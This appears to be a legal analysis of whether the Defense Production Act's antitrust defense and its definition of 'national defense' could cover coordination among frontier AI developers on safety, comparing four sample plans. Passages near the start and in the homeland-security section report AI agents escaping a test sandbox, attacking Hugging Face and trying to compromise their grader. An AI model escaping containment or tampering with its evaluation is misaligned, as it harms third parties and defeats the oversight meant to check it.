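# Whether the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense could cover frontier AI safety coordination

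## AI safety coordination, antitrust law and the Defense Production Act

US presidents use the Defense Production Act to shape private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and its best-known powers let the government put its own orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. The less familiar Section 708 allows competitors to make agreements "to help provide for the national defense", at the government's initiative and with its approval, and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits.

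In 2026 the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to ask for more legal freedom to cooperate on safety. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could in principle give them that freedom without new legislation. Whether it could do so in practice depends largely on whether the Act's definition of "national defense" covers AI safety when nobody has declared an emergency.

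### Why frontier developers want to coordinate

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly. In the passages that The Tribune reproduced in *Must slow the pace down* (2026), his first concern is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build the next generation of AI systems. He thought this had drastically sped up the field since about the summer and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

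He also pointed to a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated test environment while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity benchmark. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to compromise the system grading them, as the law firm Holland & Knight recounts in its 2026 analysis of agreements to pace AI development.

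Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that companies should act together because a race discourages even a worried developer from slowing down alone. Each developer may believe that it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going, although all of them might prefer a world in which everyone slowed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a pause by one company would change who was in front and do little else, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

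Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems. A company can do this on its own, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate globally. The second step raises the legal problem. Holland & Knight describes how limits on progress might work. If a model could, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before training it further or deploying it. Companies could also cap the computing power used for training, or restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

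Amodei conceded that some of this coordination was "legally challenging, and will require government support", and specified in a footnote that he meant "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The scope of his request is less clear. He wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller read the essay as a request to let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By October the companies were seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These requests differ because permission to hold a conversation would not protect an agreement that came out of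 it.

Some doubt that AI companies need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one for their safety talks, which had been under way for several weeks. The talks seem to concern safety cooperation, not a slowdown, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Miller also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Amodei has since turned toward legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

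### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Because almost any contract restrains trade to some degree, the Supreme Court has long interpreted the section to prohibit only unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to delay releasing a model does not violate Section 1, even if this harms its customers.

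Courts use two tests to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without examining their effects or justification. Price fixing, bid rigging, the division of markets and limits on output are in this group, which Holland & Knight traces to *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) and the cases that followed it. Under the rule of reason, which applies to most other agreements, the court examines the nature of the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of test often settles the case, because a defendant mostly cannot argue about consequences under the per se rule.

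Limits on output face the stricter test because they have the same effect as price fixing. When competitors jointly supply less, buyers have fewer choices and pay more. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote, "Horizontal price-fixing and output limitation are ordinarily condemned as a matter of law", where "horizontal" means between competitors at the same level of a market. The Court nonetheless applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league cannot offer games without some joint rules. Developers would have to argue that their own product similarly depends on joint restraint. Felstead points out that a joint pause closely fits the description of an output limitation, because rival companies would be promising one another to halt work on new models and keep them off the market. His longer treatment of the subject, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination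 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), therefore puts output restrictions first among the specific concerns that safety collaboration raises.

A good motive may not help much even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not reopen that decision for their own trade. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. That argument is plausible, but to accept it a court would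 have to count a benefit to society at large in a test of effects on competition.

Private parties can bring antitrust suits, including class actions, for treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to enforce the law. A waiver that only promised that federal agencies would not sue would therefore leave much of the companies' legal risk in place. Their lawyers would want a defense that works against every plaintiff, which is the appeal of one that Congress has written into a statute.

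### Four sample plans

"Coordination" can mean arrangements with very different legal risks under these rules. The four plans below are ordered from lowest to highest legal risk. They are hypothetical, and their clauses do not come from any company's proposal.

| Plan | Illustrative clause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing plan | Each participant will notify the others within 48 hours of any attack on its systems, serious model vulnerability, safety incident or attempt to copy its models. | Lowest |
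| Shared-testing plan | No participant will release a model before running the agreed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and reporting the results. | Moderate |
| Staged-release plan | For its first 60 days, participants will offer a new model only to government agencies and to defenders of critical infrastructure. | High |
| Joint-slowdown plan | No participant will train a model above an agreed amount of computing power until independent evaluators certify that the stated safety conditions hold. | Highest |

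The information-sharing plan leaves every company free to build and sell what it likes. The Indian Express reported that several experts discussing Amodei's proposal pointed to an earlier statement by the US antitrust authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect much the same exchanges, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to attach such an exemption to the annual defense bill. The plan becomes risky if the reports include commercial secrets along with the security data. An account of problems in a training run could easily disclose the run's size and when its developer hoped to release the model, which rivals could use to match one another's schedules.

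The risk of shared testing depends on what happens after the test. In the version above, every developer must run the tests and report the results, but each decides for itself whether to release its model. This resembles the work of an industry standards body. If the participants also promised not to release any model that failed, they would be agreeing to withhold products from the market, and the plan would move much closer to the bottom of the table. Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction between companies that invest jointly in safety research while setting their own timelines and companies that agree to slow down together.

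The staged-release plan crosses that line for a limited time. Felstead describes output restrictions as agreements to limit the production, development or availability of products, and a rule that keeps a finished model from the public for 60 days plainly limits availability. The participants could answer that the delay is short and that defenders need the time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. But they would still have agreed on whom to serve and when, and a court that saw the plan as simply a limit on supply might never consider that explanation.

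The purpose of the joint-slowdown plan is the restraint itself. Felstead examines the most developed proposal of this kind, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and the models meet defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure alone, there is little antitrust concern. If all of them sign a formal agreement to stop, they risk per se condemnation. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. Felstead notes that a pause would need commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for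 defection to work, and that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed.

### Section 708 in outline

Section 708 opens by providing that nothing in the Act gives anyone immunity from the antitrust laws, or a defense to an antitrust action, except as subsection (j) provides. The rest of the section sets out how a group of companies can qualify for that exception.

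The government must initiate any voluntary agreement under Section 708 of the Act. The President must first find that conditions could directly threaten the national defense or the programs that prepare for it, and may then consult industry and other interests so that they can make an agreement. The President can delegate this power to Senate-confirmed officials. These officials must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, at least ten days before approaching companies, and must also have the Attorney General's approval. Developers may lobby for an agreement, but they cannot write one among themselves and submit it for approval. Section 708 also does not protect talks that companies hold on their own, so if no official initiated the discussions between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under the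 Act, their legality depends on ordinary antitrust law.

Two officials must then clear an agreement before it takes effect. The official who will administer the agreement must approve it and certify that it is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The participants can afterward adopt plans of action, which are documented methods for carrying out the agreement and need the same approvals. The antitrust authorities therefore have real influence over any AI agreement, and it is doubtful that they would be sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion, and Section 708 does not let him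 veto an agreement.

The government currently uses the process for more traditional goods. In June 2026 President Trump found that constraints in the munitions industry might threaten the national defense, and he delegated authority to the Secretary of War to establish voluntary agreements among manufacturers. According to a law firm's primer on Mondaq, such agreements can cover conduct like sharing supply-chain data and planning together for shortages. Nuclear-fuel companies have an agreement to expand capacity. In both industries the companies coordinate to produce more.

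Subsection (j) of Section 708 gives participants a defense that they must prove, although lawyers often call it an exemption and Congress itself uses the word "immunity" in one subsection. A company that raises the defense must show that it complied with Section 708 and its regulations, that it acted in accordance with the agreement, and that its conduct fell within the agreement's scope. The President or a designee must also have authorized the agreement and actively supervised it. Even then, the defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Actions taken while the parties are still developing an agreement can also qualify, provided that the President initiated the agreement. Within these limits the protection is broad. It covers civil and criminal actions under both federal and state antitrust laws, so it applies even against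 plaintiffs who would not be bound by a federal promise not to sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the usual alternative for joint research and standard-setting, offers less protection because it gives qualifying ventures only rule-of-reason treatment and a limit on damages.

Congress added safeguards against collusion. Meetings at which companies develop an agreement must have a government official as chair, the antitrust authorities in attendance, and a verbatim transcript. Interested persons may attend and submit their views unless the subject falls under an exception for sensitive matters. A federal employee also attends meetings to carry out the agreement, and the participants must keep records for inspection and be reasonably representative of their industry or segment. The administering official or the Attorney General can modify or end the agreement at any time,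 and it expires after five years unless both renew it.

### The chain of premises

Any of the four plans must meet four conditions to gain this protection. One is that the plan falls within the Act's definition of "national defense", which covers energy, homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection as well as the military. There is an obvious argument that an information-sharing plan aimed at cyberattacks fits this definition. Shared tests for a model that might escape its developer's control need a longer argument.

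The agreement must also help provide for that defense, and a connection to it may not be enough. The joint-slowdown plan looks weakest on this requirement, because its participants would agree to build less of a technology that the government may want more of, under a statute that Congress wrote largely to raise production. That plan also has the most need of an antitrust defense, whereas companies may be able to carry out a careful information-sharing plan without Section 708.

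The responsible officials must also be able to find that a threat exists, that the agreement is needed and that no less anticompetitive alternative is available. They will have more difficulty certifying the need for a special agreement if ordinary law already permits most of what a plan contains.

Finally, the result must hold up in court. The primer on Mondaq reports no published decisions on Section 708's protection. A developer that joined an AI safety agreement would rely on untested text, and might learn what "national defense" means only after a competitor, a customer or a state sued it.

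## What the Act means by national defense

Section 708 protects only agreements that "help provide for the national defense". Congress defined "national defense" for the whole Act in section 4552(14) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. One sentence of the definition lists what the term "means", and the other adds two things that it "includes".

| Words of the definition | What they cover |
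|---|---|
| Means "programs for military and energy production or construction" | Making weapons, equipment and energy, and building the facilities for them |
| "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation" | Military aid, and help for other countries' vital systems |
| "homeland security" | Efforts against terrorism, under a separate definition in the Act |
| "stockpiling" | Reserves of strategic materials |
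| "space" | Space programs, whether or not they are military |
| "any directly related activity" | Activities closely tied to the fields above |
| Includes "emergency preparedness activities" under title VI of the Stafford Act | Preparation for hazards under the main federal disaster-relief statute |
| Includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" | Keeping the country's vital systems running |

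The definition applies the word "military" only to production, construction and foreign assistance. It does not list military operations separately, so they probably count as activities directly related to a listed program. The Act's other definitions could cover software, though it is not an obvious example of "production or construction." "Materials" can include technical information that accompanies a product, and "industrial resources" include services and processes that the defense industrial base needs.

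### "Means", "includes" and "programs"

Drafters of statutes normally write "means" when a definition is complete and "includes" when it gives examples. Section 4552 uses both words, defining critical infrastructure with "means" and homeland security with "includes." Congress wrote that national defense "means" programs in a list of fields, so the list seems to be complete. An agreement does not qualify merely because it makes the country safer or because a President regards its subject as a matter of national security.

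The sentence with "includes" is harder to interpret. Congress probably added emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection to a list it had already finished, which would explain the definition's awkward shape. Developers would then have to fit each plan under one of the subjects the definition names. The two fields could instead be examples, in which case unlisted subjects might also count, but that reading would defeat the purpose of "means" in the previous sentence.

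The first list covers only "programs" in the fields it names, and the Act does not define that word. In the Act's opening findings, Congress presented "preparedness programs" as part of the government's own effort and said the Act gives the President powers "to shape national defense preparedness programs". This suggests that "programs" means organized government efforts rather than any private activity on the same subject.

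Executive practice supports that interpretation. President Obama's 2012 Executive Order 13603 lets officials use the Act's priority-order powers only for programs that a designated Secretary has approved in writing. The Secretary of Defense decides on military programs and the Secretary of Energy on energy programs. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides on all other programs, including civil defense, according to a 2023 report to Congress. The written-approval rule does not apply to voluntary agreements, but it shows how the executive branch has understood the word.

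Developers would be safer if their plan served a separate program, such as a military project built on a frontier model or a federal effort to keep biological weapons from terrorists. If no suitable program exists, the government could create one first, since the definition does not require a program to be old. One could argue that a voluntary agreement is itself a program because the government must initiate it, but then every agreement that officials sponsored would be part of the national defense, and the requirement that an agreement help provide for the national defense would exclude nothing.

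### How Congress widened the term

Congress organized the 1950 definition by agency. It covered the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". The definition was circular, and it was also loose because an indirect concern could be enough.

In 1953 Congress rewrote the definition and added construction, military assistance to foreign nations and stockpiling. That year it also let the Act's powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and real estate credit expire. The narrower Act that remained dealt mainly with supply and could continue after the Korean War.

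Congress added space to the Act's definition of national defense in 1970, which settled the status of a field where military and civilian work overlapped heavily. Those who think the definition could cover AI can cite this as a precedent for treating a whole technological field as national defense without asking whether each project is military. Opponents could reply that Congress covered space by amendment and has not added AI.

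In 1994 Congress amended the definition to add emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, which includes preparing for hazards that have nothing to do with a foreign enemy. In 2003 it added critical infrastructure protection and restoration, without specifying who or what the threat must be. These two additions are the best evidence that Congress intended "national defense" to have a civilian side.

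Congress last changed the definition in 2009, when it added homeland security and assistance for foreign countries' critical infrastructure. It also broadened other parts of the Act beyond the military. It replaced "domestic defense industrial base" with "domestic industrial base", moved the power to identify certain essential equipment from the Secretary of Defense to the President, and dropped the requirement that the equipment be military.

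The 2023 report to the U.S. Congress calls the result a "substantial expansion" of the original term. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". The text has not changed since 2009, so any later expansion has come from presidents and their lawyers.

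The history is good evidence that the term no longer depends on war, but weaker evidence that officials may add new fields by analogy, because Congress has repeatedly added them by name. Members of Congress still propose such additions. One Senate bill, S. 3600, would add housing to the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). But an amendment can also confirm a power that officials already use. Two administrations relied on the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic although the definition did not mention public health. The absence of AI from the text is therefore a real difficulty for developers, but it does not settle whether the definition could cover safety coordination.

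### Homeland security and critical technology

Under the Act, homeland security "includes efforts" to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States, make the country less vulnerable to terrorism, limit the damage from an attack and recover from one. These efforts all concern terrorism, but because Congress wrote "includes", officials can argue that efforts against other domestic threats also qualify.

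That argument has limits, because a court would probably expect an unlisted effort to resemble the listed ones. Sabotage by a hostile state resembles terrorism fairly closely, but a laboratory accident does not. And if homeland security already covered every kind of domestic disaster, the separate entries for emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure would add little.

This creates a problem for loss-of-control risks, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had real victims, but the attackers were AI agents that had escaped from a test. Section 4552 does not define terrorism, which in ordinary usage involves people who use violence for political ends. Developers could point to the Act's findings, which refer to preparing for "natural or man-caused disasters", a phrase that would cover a runaway AI system. But findings explain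 why Congress passed a law, and although a court can use them to choose between two meanings of a phrase, it cannot easily use them to add an entry to a closed definition.

The Act also defines critical technology to include "any technology designated by the President to be essential to the national defense". Until 2009, the definition covered technologies in certain government plans and other "emerging or dual use technology" that the President chose. Congress removed the reference to those plans, so the definition now depends on presidential designation. A President could very likely designate frontier AI.

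Such a designation would matter most for funding, because the Act authorizes loans and purchases to relieve shortages of items based on a critical technology. It would help a safety agreement less, because the definition of national defense does not list critical technology, and a President who designates a technology has to rely on what that definition already covers. The designation would still be useful evidence that protecting frontier models from theft or sabotage is directly related to a defense program. It would complicate the joint-slowdown plan, because participants would have to explain why they were producing less of something the President had just called essential.

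### The four plans under the military, terrorism and "directly related" phrases

Munitions are the easy case for comparison because companies that remove bottlenecks in missile production contribute to military production on any reading of the words. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's industrial-policy official, had worked for months on a voluntary agreement to bring defense companies together over "nasty issues in the supply chain or industrial base".

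**Military use of frontier models.** If the armed forces buy a frontier model, or a contractor builds one into a military system, supplying it could also count as military production. Developers that share data about attacks on the model, or test whether it behaves reliably in that system, then help the military program directly. This argument is harder to make because developers sell much the same model to everyone.

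This is a minor problem for the information-sharing plan, since a weakness in the commercial version of a model is probably in the military version too. It is more serious for the shared-testing plan, which applies to every release, including models the armed forces will never use. The staged-release plan plainly helps the armed forces by giving them new models early. Its 60-day wait for the public is harder to justify on military grounds, because the armed forces could get a model early without a fixed delay for everyone else.

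The joint-slowdown plan does worst here because a cap on training would limit the models available to the armed forces as well as to everyone else. The participants could exempt military models, but a single training run for a general-purpose model can serve both military and civilian customers, so the exemption might leave the cap with little effect.

**AI-assisted weapons terrorism.** If a model could guide a small group through producing a dangerous pathogen, testing for that ability before release would almost literally be an effort to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism. Congress also declared as policy that officials should use the Act's powers for that purpose. The biological tests in the shared-testing plan therefore have one of the strongest textual claims in any of the plans to count as national defense. Cyber tests have a reasonable claim where terrorists are among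 the likely attackers. The loss-of-control tests would need support from another part of the definition, so a careful drafter would state a separate purpose for each kind of test.

The staged-release plan could also count as homeland security if its head start let defenders repair weaknesses that terrorists might exploit. This argument is stronger for software than for biology, because 60 days would rarely be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

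Even the joint-slowdown plan could be argued to fall under the Act's definition of homeland security, in a way that it could not under the military phrase. If developers agreed to pause until they could show that their models would not help anyone build a biological weapon, the pause would be an effort to prevent terrorist attacks. The definition of homeland security also does not mention production. The argument would be much weaker for a pause that lasted until models were safe in every respect.

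The information-sharing plan also covers attempts by foreign rivals to copy participants' models. A foreign company might steal a model's trained parameters, or it might train its own system on the model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. Neither is terrorism in any normal sense, and guarding a trade secret is not military production, so developers would have to rely on the definition's phrase "any directly related activity".

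Theft of a model in military use is closely related to national defense, because the thief could study the copy for weaknesses in an American military system. For a purely commercial model, the argument needs more steps: a rival copies the model, the rival's government adopts the result for military purposes, and the United States loses an advantage. Developers could cite Congress's finding that the industrial capacity behind military production is "deeply and directly influenced by" the competitiveness of the whole industrial economy. The word "directly" helps them, but the finding also applies to steelmakers and chip designers, so it excludes very little as a test of what is directly related. The finding also counts against a joint slowdown, which might deliberately give up part of a competitive lead.

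Executive Order 13603 suggests a stricter approach. It divides "directly related" activities among the Secretaries by field, so that those related to military programs go to the Secretary of Defense and those related to energy go to the Secretary of Energy. On that approach, a plan's sponsors should be able to name the program it relates to.

| Plan | Military production | Homeland security | Directly related activity |
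|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing plan | Good for models in military use | Good for terrorist threats | Good for theft of military models, arguable for commercial ones |
| Shared-testing plan | Good for military systems, weak for other releases | Strong for biological tests, weak for loss of control | Arguable where the armed forces use the same model |
| Staged-release plan | Early access helps, but the public delay is hard to justify | Arguable, mainly for cyber defense | Arguable if defenders of military systems need the time |
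| Joint-slowdown plan | Very weak | Arguable if the conditions concern terrorist weapons | Weak |

### A narrow and a broad reading

On the narrow reading, these phrases describe a closed list of government programs that does not include AI. A safety plan qualifies only as far as it serves an identified military program or an effort against terrorism. "Directly" excludes benefits that come from the general health of an industry or the general safety of a technology. The 1950 definition allowed an indirect connection to national defense, but the present one does not. Congress also stated in the Act that officials should carry out its plans and programs "with due consideration for promoting efficiency and competition", so a court should hesitate to read ambiguous words broadly to permit a restraint of trade. The biological tests and much of the information-sharing plan would still qualify under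 this reading, but most of the rest would need to fit another part of the definition.

The broad reading relies on the breadth of the fields Congress listed and of the phrase "any directly related activity". A program for military production covers much more than manufacturing. If the armed forces and their contractors come to depend on a few frontier models, a serious defect in one model could damage many defense programs at once. Making those models safe would then be directly related to all of those programs, even if the models also had other users. On this view, even a temporary slowdown could qualify, provided officials had concluded that the next generation of models would endanger the programs that relied on it.

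The broad reading has no obvious limit, since the armed forces also depend on cloud computing, banks and universities. Energy is perhaps the closest parallel to a general-purpose technology on which everything else relies, and Congress named it in the definition instead of leaving it to the catch-all. The narrow reading therefore seems stronger where a plan covers commercial models with no particular connection to the armed forces or terrorism.

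Neither reading requires the President to declare an emergency, since the military and homeland security phrases contain no such condition. The Act's definition of the domestic industrial base goes further by referring to national defense requirements "during peacetime, national emergency, or war". Congress evidently thought the country has national defense needs in peacetime.

### What happens when the definition expires

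Section 708 is permanent, but the section that defines "national defense" is not. Most of the Act expires on a date that Congress must keep extending. The Congressional Research Service identifies four exceptions: Section 708, the review of foreign investment, the protection for companies that comply with orders under the Act, and a provision limiting wage and price controls and compulsory work on chemical or biological weapons. The definitions section is not among them, and the U.S. Code marks it as terminating with the temporary provisions.

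Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025, then revived it in November through January 30, 2026. In December, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026.

On September 2, 2026, President Trump signed a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) describes the law as extending "various expiring programs and authorities" to December 11, but the article does not name the Defense Production Act. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that the law also extended federal cybersecurity information-sharing authorities to the same date.

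The administration's conduct after September 30 is better evidence of what happened to the Act. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that on October 22 Trump determined that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defense and invoked the Act to support them. He acted under Section 303, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), and that section is subject to the sunset.

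In the same week, the administration announced $42 million under the Act for a natural gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Congress had made the money available until September 2027, but the administration still needed legal authority to spend it. The stopgap law very probably extended the Act to December 11. This is still an inference, because the administration wanted to use the Act and so may not be the best judge of whether it was still in force.

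The December deadline left the same problem unsolved, because a new spending law would not automatically renew the Defense Production Act. Congress would have to include an extension in that law or pass one separately. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass full-year spending bills, extend the stopgap again or combine the two. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that by December 3 the White House budget office had sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in a further stopgap running to March 31, and that the annual defense bill was unfinished.

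If the definitions lapse while Section 708 continues, a court will have to decide what "national defense" means without them. It could hold that the term keeps its defined meaning, which seems the more sensible result. Congress made Section 708 permanent while the term had that meaning, and it is unlikely to have wanted the scope of every agreement to change whenever it let the definitions lapse. But a terminated section ordinarily has no further effect, and Congress chose to exempt Section 708 from the sunset without exempting the definitions.

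A court that took the termination literally would give "national defense" its ordinary meaning, the protection of a country against attack, mainly by foreign enemies. Energy, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure would no longer be explicitly covered, so a safety plan that relied on one of them would be harder to justify. Plans against foreign copying might do slightly better, because the ordinary meaning does not require a "program" and easily covers keeping military technology from an adversary.

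The Act's findings might limit the effect of a lapse. The sunset clause, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would amend, lists the titles of the Act that expire. The findings and the statement of policy come before the first title, so they arguably remain in force. They refer to terrorism, man-caused disasters and the protection of critical infrastructure, and a court could use them to give "national defense" something close to its defined meaning.

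Congress can also repair a gap retroactively. The Act expired on October 20, 1990, and when Congress renewed it on August 17, 1991, it made the renewal effective from the day of expiry. Developers could not safely rely on a similar fix, because they might have to act for months under a section of uncertain scope, and a competitor could sue them before Congress acted.

Timing would therefore matter to an AI agreement. If officials made their findings and approved the agreement while the definition was in force, the participants would have a good argument that a later lapse did not undo the approval, because Section 708 and its antitrust defense would continue. Officials who started the process during a lapse would have weaker legal support. They could reduce the risk by describing a purpose that fits both the statutory and ordinary meanings of "national defense", such as protecting military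 AI systems from foreign attack.

### Pending changes to the definition

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, is the main proposal for a longer renewal of the statute. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would extend the statute to September 30, 2031, and add public health to the definition of national defense, including "public health emergency preparedness and response activities". That addition could help the biological part of the shared-testing plan, because preparing for a dangerous outbreak would count as national defense even if no terrorist was involved.

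The bill would not add AI to the definition of national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would study how AI and several other technologies affect activities essential to the national defense. The subcommittee's work could later help officials show that AI safety is directly related to a defense program.

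The bill also would not close the gap in the sunset clause. It would renumber section 708 as section 308 and the definitions as section 302, but exempt only section 308 from the 2031 expiry. If Congress did not extend the law by then, courts would face the same question about the missing definition.

H.R. 7688 might clarify whether a voluntary agreement requires an emergency. The bill would restrict the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, but it would not restrict voluntary agreements in this way. If Congress enacted this difference, developers could cite it as evidence that Congress chose not to require an emergency for agreements.

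Two procedural changes would also affect AI developers. Officials would still have to consult the antitrust authorities before approaching companies, but they would no longer have to do so at least ten days in advance. Anyone challenging an action under the Act in a civil suit would have to file in the federal appeals court in Washington. It is unclear whether this would apply to an ordinary antitrust suit in which the participants cited the government's approval only as a defense.

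As of August 13, 2026, no senator had introduced a companion bill. In June, the sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, had also proposed adding the DPA Modernization Act to the annual defense bill, through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). This was a plausible route because Congress had used the previous year's defense bill to extend the Defense Production Act. If the current Congress does not pass the legislation before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

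## Whether AI safety counts as critical infrastructure protection

The Act's definition of national defense includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", and developers could make two arguments that this covers safety coordination. The first is that frontier models endanger power grids, water systems and hospitals, so making the models safer protects that infrastructure. The second is that the models, their weights (the trained parameters) and the data centers that run them are themselves infrastructure. The first argument is stronger, but it works mainly for plans that address cyberattacks.

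### What the Act means by critical infrastructure

Paragraph (2) of GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4552* defines critical infrastructure as "any systems and assets, whether physical or cyber-based", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "degradation or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact on national security". National security here includes the country's economic security and "national public health or safety".

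The "so vital" test concerns how much the country relies on a system, which depends on whether the system has a substitute. The "debilitating impact" test concerns how much national damage losing the system would cause. A regional power grid passes both. A small town's water plant is essential to the town, but losing it would hardly debilitate the country. Officials could argue that the nation's water plants form one system, especially if many run the same software and share its flaws.

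The government also keeps a list of critical infrastructure sectors, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *OT Cybersecurity for Business*, from the consultancy Booz Allen, puts the number of sectors at 16. They include energy, water, health care, financial services and information technology, but AI does not have a sector of its own. Developers could plausibly claim a place in information technology, but this would do little to show that their systems are critical infrastructure under the Act, which refers to particular systems and assets and does not mention sectors. The list also includes commercial facilities such as hotels and shopping centers, few of which are vital to the country in the sense the Act requires.

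Until 2009 the Act separately defined a "critical industry for national security", and the President could add industries to that category. Congress then repealed the term and did not give the President a similar power over critical infrastructure. Officials who call frontier AI critical infrastructure therefore have to show that it meets the two tests.

Other features of the text help developers. Unlike emergency preparedness, which Congress tied to the Stafford Act, infrastructure protection does not depend on another statute. It also does not require an emergency, since people normally protect a system before anything happens to it. However, the phrase "any directly related activity" appears in the definition's other sentence and probably does not cover infrastructure. If it does not, a safety plan would have to be infrastructure protection, not just closely related to it.

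### The threat argument

The threat argument needs four premises:

1. Power grids, water systems, hospitals and similar systems are critical infrastructure.
2. Frontier models can seriously damage these systems, or help people to do so.
3. Coordination among developers would reduce the danger.
4. Reducing the danger in this way is "protection" within the meaning of the Act.

Few dispute the first premise for large systems, but the threat from AI extends well beyond them. In April 2026 the British business secretary, Liz Kendall, warned that criminals would also target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. An agreement to protect every business from hacking would cover far more than the systems the Act describes, so its sponsors would have to show that those systems were among the main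 beneficiaries.

### Evidence that models can attack vital systems

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practice attacks). On one range, "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as having 32 steps, including stealing credentials and moving between machines.

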